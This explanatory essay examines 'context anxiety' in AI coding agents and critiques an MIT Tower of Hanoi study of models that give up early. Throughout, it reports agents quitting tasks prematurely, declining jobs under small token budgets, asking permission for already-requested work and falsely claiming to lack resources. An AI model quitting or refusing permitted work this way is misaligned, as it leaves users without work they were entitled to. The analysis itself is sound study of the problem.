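The team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary notes. For the handover, Prabaker and Wilson recommend a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up and whether each fix worked, and a project description that the agent keeps up to date. After step 4 of the web-shop session, such a log might record that the code charges a customer again after a timeout, that a fix is in place, and which two tests still fail. In the next session, the agent could read a few hundred tokens of log instead of the 59,000 tokens of test output.

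Anthropic says resets make the harness more complicated, use more tokens and add delays. The agent also starts the new session with only what is in the files, so anything it didn't write down earlier is lost unless it can work it out from the code.

The popularity of this design is not evidence that many builders saw context anxiety, because they had good reasons to start fresh, including context rot and lost details, before anyone described the behavior. The "Ralph Wiggum" technique, in which a script repeatedly feeds a coding agent the same prompt, often in fresh sessions, dates from July 2025, two months before Sonnet 4.5 came out. It is also easy to try. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version in an evening with a short script and a JSON file.

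### What the prompt instructions change

A developer can also change what the model expects without changing the harness. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still includes, almost word for word, the sample instruction it published for Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025, with a notice about compaction and a request not to stop early.

The notice tells the model that it can continue "indefinitely from where you left off". The token count stays the same, but the model now expects to continue from a summary when the window fills, rather than to stop. If Sonnet 4.5 stopped early because it treated the end of the window as the end of the task, the notice is aimed at that mistake.

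But the instruction also contains orders, such as "Never artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining". A model can follow an order like that without changing any estimate or expectation, so if the full instruction works, a developer can't tell whether the notice or the order made the difference. Running some sessions with only the notice and others with only the order would help to separate their effects.

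The notice also needs to be true, because in a harness that does not compact the context, an agent that relied on it might keep working until the API rejected a request or cut off a response, possibly with work unsaved.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers a later model, describes rare cases of "context-budget concern", in which the model suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens in very long sessions, most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic therefore advises developers to avoid showing such counts where they can. If the harness must show one, they can add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining".

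That sentence describes how much space is left, not what happens at the limit, so it can become false. If a developer puts it in the system prompt, it will still be there when the countdown reaches 8,000 tokens. A developer could avoid this by having the harness send the reassurance only while it is true.

The advice differs sharply from Anthropic's position in 2025, when it expected a running count to help prevent models from abandoning tasks. It is also the most direct statement by a builder that telling a model how many tokens remain can trigger the behaviour. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or how many tokens were left in these sessions. Harnesses that show a countdown may also tend to run very long sessions, in which case some of the effect attributed to the countdown would be due to session length.

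### From Sonnet 4.5 to the Claude 5 models

Anthropic reported that the behaviour faded in later models, but its accounts differ on when and how completely. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior on its own", so its engineers could drop the resets and run each build as one continuous session with compaction. In April, it wrote that the behaviour "was gone" in Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". In the talk by Prabaker and Wilson, however, Prabaker says that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.6.

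The earlier date has better support, because both posts give it and the March post describes builds in which Opus 4.5 ran without resets. The disagreement could partly come from the written account of the talk, which uses "context anxiety" more loosely for any rush to finish near the limit. That would include sensible wrapping up when space really is short.

Anthropic reports running the same harness on both models, which is the right way to test whether Opus 4.5 was free of context anxiety, but it doesn't state how many runs it compared. The builds described in March are harder to interpret because their harness added a second agent that tested the application. After each stage of the work, this evaluator clicked through the running program and failed the stage if any criterion fell below a threshold. It checked 27 criteria in one stage of building a video game maker. An agent that finished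 early would have had its work sent back, so Opus 4.5 may have tried to stop early even though the system as a whole kept going until the applications were finished.

Switching to Opus 4.5 may also have removed the token countdown, since Anthropic's pages conflict on whether that model received one. Judging by Anthropic's later experience with Fable 5, removing the countdown might by itself have reduced early stopping.

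Agents still left work unfinished. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to build a browser-based music studio in about four hours, for $124. The building agent worked coherently for more than two hours, but the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic did not blame the context window for these gaps. A user who found the same fault in Sonnet 4.5's work could easily have attributed it to context anxiety.

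The evidence on the Claude 5 models comes mainly from Anthropic's prompting guides, which describe behaviour that developers may need to correct. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* does not warn about context budgets and reports that the model's reasoning and tool use stay consistent throughout its million-token window. This is weak evidence that the problem is absent, because such guides cover only the most common complaints.

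Fable 5.1 sometimes stops before the work is done. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that it may announce its next step without taking it, or ask permission for something the user has already requested. The recommended prompt includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long", but Anthropic attributes much of the prompt's effect to its opening sentence, which says that the model is working autonomously. The text after that sentence adds that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. This suggests that many of these stops come from the model treating the user as available to reply, rather than treating its context as nearly full.

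In November 2026, Anthropic still listed early stopping as something to watch for. It named "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the differences between Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, and "finishing long tasks" among those for Fable 5.2. Neither entry gives a cause.

### Reports from outside Anthropic

Cognition's later experience is consistent with steady improvement. In a customer story that Anthropic published in July 2026, Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, recalls that agents before Fable 5 could stay on task for a few minutes, "maybe an hour". He then left Fable 5 running overnight and found it had made real progress for eight hours. The story has no figures for context use, so readers can't tell how often Devin compacted the history or how close the model came to a limit.

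Running time is a poor measure of context anxiety, because a harness that restarts the agent whenever it stops can produce a very long run from a model that stops often. Prabaker and Wilson mention runs of roughly 30 hours with Sonnet 4.5, the model best known for context anxiety.

Alberti also describes a kind of early stopping unrelated to space in the context window. Earlier models investigating a fault would stop at the first plausible cause in the logs. Alberti attributes this to training that taught them to always give an answer.

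Individual users have even less information. Zac, who could not see how full the context window was, reports in *How context length affects Claude Code behavior (what I have noticed)* that the agent follows instructions precisely at first but less strictly as a session goes on. For example, when told not to add any dependencies (outside code that a program relies on), it adds some that only developers use. Context rot would explain this pattern at least as well as context anxiety, because following an instruction loosely saves little or no space.

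In a long session, an agent can also persist for too long. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recounts how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing an old Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard who wants it only in a later remake. Breunig calls this context poisoning: a false statement gets into the context and the model keeps relying on it. The agent would have done better to give up sooner, and a general instruction never to stop early could have made things worse.

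### What a successful fix reveals about the cause

Some fixes prevent early stopping without addressing its cause. Prabaker and Wilson describe one example, the Claude Code plugin for the Ralph Wiggum technique. The plugin keeps the agent in one session with compaction and returns it to the task whenever it tries to stop, until the agent declares the work complete or reaches a maximum number of rounds. This should help whether the agent stopped because of a low token count, a run of failures or a habit of asking for permission, so its success wouldn't show which of these was responsible.

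Most other fixes change several things at once:

| Fix | What it changes | Early stops it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reset with a written handover | Length of the text, record of past failures, space left, any token count | Those caused by almost anything that builds up during a session |
| Notice that the harness will compact | What the model expects at the limit | Those caused by taking the end of the window for the end of the job |
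| Order not to stop early | What the model is supposed to do | Those from any cause, if the model obeys |
| Removal of a token countdown | The number in the prompt | Those caused by reading a low number |
| Newer model | Training, and possibly the token count | Those from almost any cause |

Resets may therefore have worked with Sonnet 4.5 because the model had a false belief about how much space it had left. They could also have worked because they remove the record of failed attempts, since Xia and colleagues found that agents give up after many of them. Removing a countdown is more informative than a reset, because the task, the model and nearly all of the text can stay the same. To test its effect properly, a developer would run the same tasks many times with and without the countdown, and record how many tokens were left each time the agent stopped.

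Builders have little reason to run such tests once a fix works, and the fix then stays in the harness when the model changes. Anthropic writes that every part of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". When the assumption stops being true, that part still adds work. Suppose a project has 200 features that each take 40,000 tokens of work. A harness that resets after every feature makes the agent work out where the project stands about 200 times. If the harness instead compacts at 180,000 tokens and each summary brings the context back to 24,000, nearly four features fit between summaries, and the agent has to resume from a summary only about 50 times.

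Cognition's workaround needed a context window larger than the standard one. Opus 5's default window of a million tokens is also its maximum, so developers have no larger window to switch on. They can still limit how much of it the agent uses.

Anthropic warns that skills (reusable instruction files) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports removing more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This suggests that the cuts didn't harm ordinary coding, but it is weaker evidence about an instruction that matters only near the end of a very long session, unless the tests include such sessions.

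When Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness, it made radical cuts, could not match the original performance and found it hard to tell which parts had mattered. It then removed one part at a time and checked the result. Wilson says in the talk that developers should also rely on their own tests, along with the needs of the job, when choosing between fresh sessions and a continuous one. The model's name alone is not enough to decide whether resets are needed, especially since Anthropic's staff disagree about which model stopped needing resets.

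## Task budgets, and the end of automatic counts in newer Claude models

A developer who moves an agent from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 loses the running token count, because the API doesn't add the token-count tags to Sonnet 5.5's prompts. In October 2026, an Anthropic page listed Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as receiving the tags. Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families don't receive them. By November, the page no longer listed Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5, but Anthropic's prompting guide still named all four models late that month, so those two probably still receive the tags.

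Anthropic may not have removed anything from most of the models without tags. Fable and Mythos are new families, and Opus 4.6 is on neither list. Anthropic clearly dropped the count in Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, since their predecessors have it.

Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for the change. The prompting guide's summaries of how Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 differ from earlier models don't mention the missing count. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't mention it either, though Opus 5 already lacked the tags. In the Fable 5 guide, Anthropic tells harness builders to avoid showing the model a countdown, but it doesn't connect that advice with its own tags.

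Anthropic has also softened its claims about the count. In early 2026, it still used the cooking show comparison and wrote that the count let a model take "maximum advantage" of its tokens. By October, it had dropped both and wrote only that the count lets the model manage long tasks without guessing how many tokens are left.

The change also makes Sonnet 5.5 harder to compare with Sonnet 5 on long jobs, because the training and the token count changed at the same time. Anthropic still lists early stopping among the things to watch for in Haiku 5.5, so the problem hasn't disappeared along with the tags.

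### How a task budget works

For the models without tags, Anthropic points developers to task budgets, which it launched in public beta with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A task budget is a token allowance the developer sets for one task, and the model receives it as a countdown. No model that gets the automatic tags supports task budgets, and Opus 4.6 seems to have neither.

The feature is off unless a developer asks for it. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer adds a beta header to the request and a setting such as this one:

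```
"task_budget": {"type": "tokens", "total": 64000}
```

The API rejects any total below 20,000 tokens. The budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message, including its thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text. This can take many requests if the model keeps calling tools. The API inserts the countdown itself, and the number falls while the model is writing as well as when tool results arrive. That fixes one weakness of the older tags, which don't update between tool calls.

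The API does not stop the model when the countdown reaches zero. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may go over it to finish something that would be worse to interrupt. The enforced limit is still max_tokens, which applies to each request separately. Anthropic's sample request sets a budget of 64,000 tokens and max_tokens to 128,000, so the model could write twice its budget in one response before the API cut it off.

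The countdown is meant to make the model pace itself. As the budget runs down, the model should finish the most important work, summarise what it found and report its progress. Anthropic notes that the model also thinks less as the budget shrinks, because thinking counts against it. Cognition or others have attributed short reasoning, summaries and early finishes to context anxiety, but here they are signs that the feature is working.

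### Why the API doesn't charge for history twice

The harness resends the conversation with every request, so a budget would run out quickly if every token sent counted against it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks some code for security problems, making two tool calls and then writing a report.

| Request | Sent by the harness | New tool result | Written by the model | Charged | Left |
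|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | – | 5,000 | 5,000 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | about 88,200 |
| 3 | about 13,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | about 81,000 |

In the second request, the harness sends back the 5,000 tokens that the model wrote in the first, plus 2,800 tokens of tool output. The API counts only the tool output, which is new to the model, and the 4,000 tokens the model then writes. The third request works the same way. The whole task uses 19,000 tokens of its budget. If the API had counted everything sent and everything written, the total would have been almost 36,000.

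The gap widens in longer sessions. In the web-shop session from the first section, the model writes 11,000 tokens and receives 165,000 tokens of tool results, which would use 176,000 tokens of the budget, leaving aside the opening instructions. The five requests together contain 417,000 tokens of input, so counting everything sent would raise the total to 428,000, and a budget of 200,000 would run out during the fourth request.

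Tool results make up 94 percent of the 176,000 tokens, so a developer who counts only the model's output will set the budget far too low. Anthropic advises developers to run typical tasks without a budget, record how many tokens each one uses, and start with a figure that would cover 99 percent of them. A developer who measured the web-shop job by its output alone would get 11,000 tokens and might choose the 20,000-token minimum to be safe. The first file the agent reads is 30,000 tokens long, so the budget would be gone after one step.

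### A spending target is not a shortage of space

The automatic tags and the task budget both give the model a number of tokens remaining, but the numbers answer different questions.

| | Automatic tags | Task budget |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | Room left in the context window | Tokens left of an allowance |
| Who sets the total | Anthropic, through the size of the window | The developer |
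| Effect of compaction by the API | The number goes up | The number doesn't go back up |
| Effect of a new user message | None, except for the space it takes | A new budget starts |
| What happens at zero | The API rejects the request or cuts off the response | The model can carry on |

Suppose the web-shop agent runs in a million-token window with a task budget of 200,000. After step 5, it has about 24,000 tokens left in its budget and 808,000 in its window. If it stops there and writes up what it has found, it is doing what the developer asked, even though the window is less than one-fifth full. Without a task budget, the same stop would look like a clear case of context anxiety.

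A developer couldn't distinguish a stop caused by a task budget from one caused by context anxiety using the API's response, because both would probably be labeled end_turn. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, only the model receives the countdown, and the usage figures in the response don't include it. Anyone investigating an early stop therefore has to check first whether the request set a budget. The model's stated reason may help, but a model that sensibly stops because its budget is nearly used up could still write, mistakenly, "I'm running out of context."

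Stopping early under a task budget can still be a mistake. The agent in Anthropic's example stops with 81,000 tokens unused because it has finished the job. If it had stopped at the same point with half the code unchecked, the budget would not have justified stopping.

A task budget can also clash with instructions that a developer wrote for older models. Anthropic's sample prompt against early stopping calls the space in the context window a "token budget". If the developer also sets a task budget, the prompt in effect tells the model to disregard the task budget too. Anthropic doesn't explain which the model should follow.

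### When the countdown is wrong

Anthropic documents two situations in which the countdown doesn't match what the developer intended, and they push the model in opposite directions.

The count of remaining tokens can be too high after compaction. When the API compacts the history in the middle of a task, it keeps track of how many tokens the model has used. When the harness does the compacting, the API receives a shorter conversation with no record of the earlier tokens, so the countdown restarts from the full total. In Anthropic's example, the budget is 128,000 tokens and the agent has used 45,000 when the harness replaces the history. The harness should pass on a remainder of 83,000. If it doesn't, the model receives the full 128,000 again and could use 173,000 in all without seeming to exceed its budget. The same reset could happen each time the harness compacts the history.

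The number can also be too low after a new user message. Each message that contains no tool results starts a new task with a new budget, but the countdown still includes the history of earlier tasks while it stays in the context. Anthropic gives the example of a user who writes "Continue." after the model has stopped because its budget ran out.

The error is largest in that case. Say the budget is 100,000 tokens and the agent stops after using 95,000. The user replies "Continue." and expects the agent to have another 100,000. If all of the history still counts, the countdown starts at about 5,000, and the agent may well stop again almost at once. To the user, the model would seem to be refusing to keep working. A developer can correct for this by raising the total to 195,000 in the next request, but changing the total prevents the API from reusing the cached prompt. The earlier history also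 stops counting if the API compacts it when the new task begins.

A third error comes from trying to keep the count accurate by lowering the remainder with each request while also sending the full history. The June 2026 version of the page warns against this. The API already counts that history, so the same tokens come off the budget twice, and the model wraps up too soon. In the security example, a harness that passed on 88,200 with the third request would leave the model with about 69,000 at the end instead of 81,000. In a longer task, the countdown would reach zero when the agent had spent only half its budget. The November version also tells developers not to lower the figure on each request.

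In the last two cases, the model reads the number correctly and acts on it sensibly. But the developer sees an agent quit with plenty of budget left, and might blame the model for a bookkeeping error in the surrounding software. The API doesn't report the countdown, so the developer has to reconstruct it to find the error.

### Budgets that are too small

In the June version, Anthropic also warned that a budget clearly too small for the task can cause "refusal-like behavior". The model might decline to start, cut the task down drastically, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic's example was a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the API accepts, for a coding job that would take several hours. It advised raising the budget before looking for any other cause.

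A refusal at the start of a task is useful evidence about why models stop. The context window is almost empty, so context rot can't be responsible, and the model hasn't yet made any failed attempts that might lead it to give up. No enforced limit would stop it at 20,000 tokens either. The remaining explanation is the number in the prompt, together with the model's estimate of how much the job needs. Cognition reported that early stopping went away when it raised the declared size of the window. Anthropic's warning describes the reverse effect, in which a low number causes early stopping.

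But neither company published rates, and the two numbers mean different things. A model that turns down a job because of a small task budget may be tracking its context window accurately and keeping to the developer's spending limit. It can also overestimate the work and refuse a job that the budget would have covered.

### Counts that developers add themselves

Some developers write their own count into the prompt, which works with any model. *Task budgets countdown* describes the one used by Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents. At the start of every turn, Bernstein gives the agent a line listing the tokens, dollars and steps it has left. By default, when a fifth of the budget remains, the agent gets one last turn to save its work and write a summary.

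The limit is real here because Bernstein kills any agent that reaches it, so an agent is right to hurry near the end. Bernstein can also send Anthropic's task-budget header to Claude Code, but Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't support task budgets, so any effect probably comes from Bernstein's own line of text.

Bernstein records how much of the budget each agent had left when it stopped. Low figures don't prove that agents use the countdown, as Bernstein claims, because Bernstein ends the work at 20 percent and an agent that ignored the countdown would also stop with little left. High figures would be more interesting if someone checked whether those agents had finished the job.

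really claude code's *context-awareness*, a plugin for Claude Code, gives the model the percentage of its context it has used and an estimate of how many more tool calls will fit. In one example, the agent has used 32 percent at about 0.38 percent per call, which leaves room for roughly 179 calls. The percentage counts up to the point at which Claude Code compacts the history, so it avoids the mismatch between the automatic tags and the harness's own threshold. The estimate of calls is shakier. Tool results in the web-shop session ranged from 1,000 to 59,000 tokens, and an average says little about the next one. The plugin's developer acknowledges that one large file can throw the figure off, and that it is briefly wrong after compaction.

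The plugin also tells the model that above 80 percent it should suggest a fresh session for any substantial new work, and above 90 percent it should wrap up. Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 treats suggesting a new session as a fault to correct. A model with this plugin would be following instructions, but an observer who didn't know about the plugin could easily report the behavior as context anxiety.

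Anthropic still recommends giving the model a number in some cases. When Fable 5.1 writes something very long at its two highest effort settings, it may draft much of the text in its thinking and then write it all out again. Anthropic suggests adding a note that states the output limit for the reply and explains that thinking counts towards it. Anthropic says the note makes the thinking much shorter on prose and code requests. The note also asks the model not to draft the whole text twice, so the number may not be the only cause. But the developer copies the limit from the request's settings and the API enforces it, so the model has little reason to guess at the limit.

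## The Tower of Hanoi experiment on models that give up early

Igbinedion and colleagues at MIT attribute context anxiety partly to models overestimating how many tokens a task needs. They tested this in a study presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, by asking models for a single long answer to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used this puzzle because the length of a correct answer can be calculated in advance.

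### The puzzle and an earlier dispute about it

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves and twelve take 4,095. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a bigger puzzle mostly means more writing and more chances to make a mistake.

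Researchers already disagreed about why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started thinking less, although they had most of their token allowance left. The researchers interpreted this as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

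Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models knew the method and chose to stop. One output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen estimated 10 tokens per move, which would fit a 12-disk solution within a 64,000-token limit, and suggested that models stopping much earlier may misjudge how much they can write. Lawsen offered little data for this, and the MIT study tried to measure it.

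### How the study identified giving up

Igbinedion and colleagues tested six models on puzzles with 2 to 8, 10 and 12 disks. With 30 problems at each of these nine sizes, that made 270 problems per model and 1,620 attempts in total, of which 1,585 remained after API errors. The 30 problems at each size are probably versions of the same puzzle. Three pegs allow six combinations of start and destination, and the study used five sets of peg labels, such as 1, 2, 3 and A, B, C, which makes 30 versions.

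The prompt's instructions were to reason first and then write every move on its own line, in the form "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C". The prompt did not mention a token limit.

Other language models then judged each reasoning trace, looking for statements that the full answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out. A remark that the puzzle was difficult did not count. The study used the results to sort failures into anxiety-driven ones, in which the model abandons the task and claims that it lacks the resources to finish, and capability-driven ones, in which the model attempts a solution and gets it wrong.

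| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition first described context anxiety, is near the bottom. The two findings are compatible because the study's judges looked for worry about the length of one answer, while Cognition described a model that hurried as its context window filled up over a session. A Hanoi prompt takes up a few hundred tokens, so the window is almost empty when the model starts.

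The judges' instructions also cover more than worry about limits. The judges would flag a model that considers a list of 1,023 moves impractical for the reader, even if it has no mistaken belief about tokens. Even Lawsen's example, about not "making this too long", could be ordinary brevity.

People found the category hard to apply too. Three annotators labelled 50 traces and agreed with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge models' agreement with the annotators' consensus was 0.42. The judges flagged as anxious 21.2 percent of the traces the annotators considered free of anxiety, and missed 20 percent of those they considered anxious.

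At that false-positive rate, the judges would flag about a fifth of a model's traces even if it never wrote anything of the kind. The anxiety-driven shares of o4 Mini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini are all lower, so the error rate may vary between models, or requiring that the model also abandon the task may remove many false alarms. Either way, judging error alone can't explain the gap between 73.4 and 10.7 percent, but the difference between 10.7 and 5.1 percent means little.

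Comparisons with o4 Mini have another weakness. Shojaee and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o-series models don't give outsiders access to their thinking. The judges may have had only the reasoning section that the prompt asked for, which could leave out doubts o4 Mini expressed earlier.

### The cost in accuracy and tokens

Giving up is more common on large puzzles, which are also the ones models get wrong, so a simple comparison of accuracy would be misleading. Igbinedion and colleagues used a regression to separate the two:

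Y = α + β₁C + μ + γ + ε

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C indicates whether the judges detected anxiety. μ accounts for differences in accuracy between models, γ accounts for differences between numbers of disks, and ε is the error term. The estimate of β₁ is −0.153, so accuracy is 15.3 percentage points lower on traces in which the judges detected anxiety. The standard error is 0.026, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20 points.

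The regression assumes that the accuracy gap between two models is the same at every puzzle size, but the study's own figures show that it varies. Sonnet 3.7 is 4 points behind Sonnet 4.5 on average, but level with it at two disks and 14 points behind at eight. Anxious traces are concentrated in the larger puzzles and in models such as Sonnet 3.7, so the regression could wrongly attribute some of the wider gap to anxiety. It may also understate the effect of anxiety at intermediate sizes, because it includes the 12-disk puzzles, where almost every attempt failed and anxiety could hardly reduce accuracy further.

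Part of the effect follows by definition, because a model that declines to write out the moves can't get the answer right. The regression does not show that the model would have succeeded if it had continued.

Among the 1,007 correct answers in the second regression, those with detected anxiety were 2,323 tokens longer, which the study reports as 54 percent. A correct answer of minimum length has a fixed number of moves, so the extra tokens are probably in the reasoning. Debating whether to list every move adds tokens by itself, even when the model then lists them all.

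Among the wrong answers, anxious traces were also longer than the others. This fits poorly with the study's explanation that models overestimate the task and stop before making any real attempt, since some of them evidently wrote a great deal first. Larger puzzles may account for part of the difference, but the study reports no controls for that comparison.

### At 12 disks, the answer did not fit

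The study describes all its problems as well within the models' limits, with sizes chosen so that the shortest solution would fit. Its appendix contradicts this for the Claude models. It gives about 25 tokens per move for Claude and 13 for the others, because Claude's tokenizer divides the same text into smaller pieces. The output limits it lists are 64,000 tokens for both Claude models, 60,000 for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi, 65,536 for Gemini and 128,000 for o4 Mini.

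| Disks | Moves | Tokens for Claude | Tokens for other models | Sonnet 3.7 accuracy | Sonnet 4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 3,175 | 1,651 | 74% | 82% |
| 8 | 255 | 6,375 | 3,315 | 41% | 55% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 25,575 | 13,299 | 8% | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 102,375 | 53,235 | 0% | 2% |

A Claude model that wrote "this answer would exceed my output limit" on a 12-disk puzzle was right, because the moves alone would exceed the limit by about 38,000 tokens. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi could fit the moves, but with fewer than 7,000 tokens left for everything else. Claude had ample room for puzzles with ten disks or fewer. It could draft every move of a 10-disk solution in its reasoning and write them all out again without reaching the limit.

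This changes the headline figure for Sonnet 3.7. Based on the accuracies in the study, the model failed about 86 of its 270 puzzles, and 73.4 percent of those failures, or 63, were labeled "anxiety-driven". Thirty of the 86 failures were at 12 disks. The study reports that Sonnet 3.7 refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles, so in close to half of the 63 failures, it was probably right that the answer wouldn't fit. Without the 12-disk puzzles, the "anxiety-driven" share would fall to around 59 percent, which is still high, and the remaining failures are much better evidence of context anxiety.

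The capability-driven failures need the same correction. Sonnet 4.5 failed about 75 puzzles, and only about eight count as anxiety-driven. More than 20 of its 12-disk failures must therefore be in the capability group, although no model could have written a complete 12-disk answer within the output limit. Context awareness may have made Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to object. If its prompts included the automatic tag, it would have seen a total of 200,000 tokens, which is enough for the answer, but not the separate output limit, which was too low.

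The reported accuracy of 2 percent for Sonnet 4.5 at 12 disks is also hard to explain. A correct answer takes 4,095 moves, which fit in 64,000 tokens only if each move takes no more than 15.6 tokens on average, and the study's figure is 25. If Claude actually used 15.6 or fewer, a correct answer could fit, and the refusals at 12 disks were less clearly justified. The study's token and accuracy figures can't both be right unless the grading accepted an incomplete list or some run had a higher limit.

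An accuracy of 2 percent also can't come from 30 attempts, since one success in 30 would be 3.3 percent. The same is true of the 98 and 99 percent reported for some models on smaller puzzles. Averaging over repeated attempts would explain these figures, but the study doesn't mention doing this. The accuracies also imply about 1,090 correct answers, while the regression includes 1,007. Even if all 35 lost attempts were correct, about 50 correct answers would still be unaccounted for. Calculations based on these accuracies, including the ones above, are therefore approximate.

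### An estimate made after the answer

The study's explanation depends on the token ratio, the model's estimate of the tokens needed divided by the number it used. Igbinedion and colleagues found that models overestimated by 24 percent when the judges detected anxiety and underestimated by 19 percent when they did not. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the estimates would be about 1,240 and 810. The study capped the ratios at the 1st and 99th percentiles to limit the influence of extreme values.

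But the model made this estimate after it had finished. The study gave it the completed solution and asked it to count the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. This tests how well a model can count the tokens in a given text. Only an estimate made before the model stopped could have caused it to stop, and the study didn't ask for one.

Giving up could even cause the overestimate. Suppose a model faces a 10-disk puzzle, writes the first 40 moves and adds that the pattern continues. At 25 tokens per move, it has written about 1,000 tokens of a solution that needs more than 25,000. If it later counts ten of the missing moves as written, its token estimate will be 25 percent too high. A model that wrote out the whole solution would have no missing moves to count.

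The two groups also contain different models and puzzles. Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 presumably supplied many of the anxious traces, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 many of the others. If the first two tend to make higher token estimates, the ratios would differ even if the estimates had no effect on when a model stops. The study doesn't describe a control for this, and its accuracy regression doesn't include the token ratio.

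*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error. Coding agents inspected a software problem and predicted how many tokens they would use to fix it, without attempting the fix. All eight models, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, tended to predict too few. Sonnet 4.5's predictions correlated best with actual use, but the correlation was only 0.39, for output tokens. An agent that underestimates a job has no reason to abandon it at the start for lack of space, and is more likely to begin and run short later.

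The two tasks are not very alike, though. Bai and colleagues counted all tokens over many requests, including history that the harness resent, so the totals ran into the millions. The most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, so even a good forecaster would often be wrong. A Hanoi solution has a known length, and a model that can calculate 2^n − 1 needs only the number of tokens per move to estimate the total. These models tend to underestimate in coding, so overestimating isn't a general trait of theirs, but they may still overestimate on puzzles.

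Researchers might also look for a forecast in the model's internal activity. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a linear formula to predict the length of an answer from this activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On ordinary questions, the formula's error was 57 to 88 percent of the error from always guessing the typical length. In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the activity along the direction the formula had found made answers to school maths problems longer, and pushing it the other way made them shorter.

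The method predicts how much the model will write, not how much the task requires, so the prediction should be low for a model that is about to give up, even if the full solution is enormous. The prediction could still help establish whether a model was already going to give a short answer when it read the puzzle or switched to one partway through. Merzouk and colleagues tested models far smaller than Sonnet 3.7, mostly on answers of a few hundred tokens, so nobody knows whether this would work for a 10-disk puzzle.

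A model could also check its token use as it writes, with a tool like the one *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes for small models. In a Hanoi puzzle, the tool could show that the first 100 moves took 2,500 tokens. The model would still have to calculate that 923 moves remain, and it would need its token limit, which is 64,000.

### Could the models have finished?

In a plain-language summary for the conference, Igbinedion and colleagues write that models "often possess the right skills but give up too early". For this to be true, a model must both know the method and be able to apply it hundreds of times without a mistake. Lawsen found that several models could write a short program that solves 15 disks, using under 5,000 tokens. That is good evidence that they know the method, but the computer running the program works out the thousands of individual moves.

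A rough calculation suggests that Sonnet 3.7 lost few correct answers by giving up. If a model has the same chance p of getting each move right, its chance of completing M moves without a mistake is p^M. Sonnet 3.7 solved 74 percent of the 7-disk puzzles, which corresponds to p = 0.9976. With that value, it should solve 55 percent at eight disks and 9 percent at ten. In the study, it solved 41 and 8 percent. For Sonnet 4.5, the same method predicts 67 percent at eight disks and 20 percent at ten, while the reported figures are 55 and 16 percent.

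At eight disks, Sonnet 3.7 scores 14 points below the prediction and Sonnet 4.5 scores 12 points below. If Sonnet 3.7 had given up on many puzzles it could have solved, it should have fallen much further below the prediction than Sonnet 4.5, which rarely gave up. More likely, Sonnet 3.7 mostly gave up on puzzles it would have got wrong anyway. The calculation is crude because the 7-disk results already include some giving up. Lawsen also considers this kind of formula too simple, because models can detect their limits and adapt.

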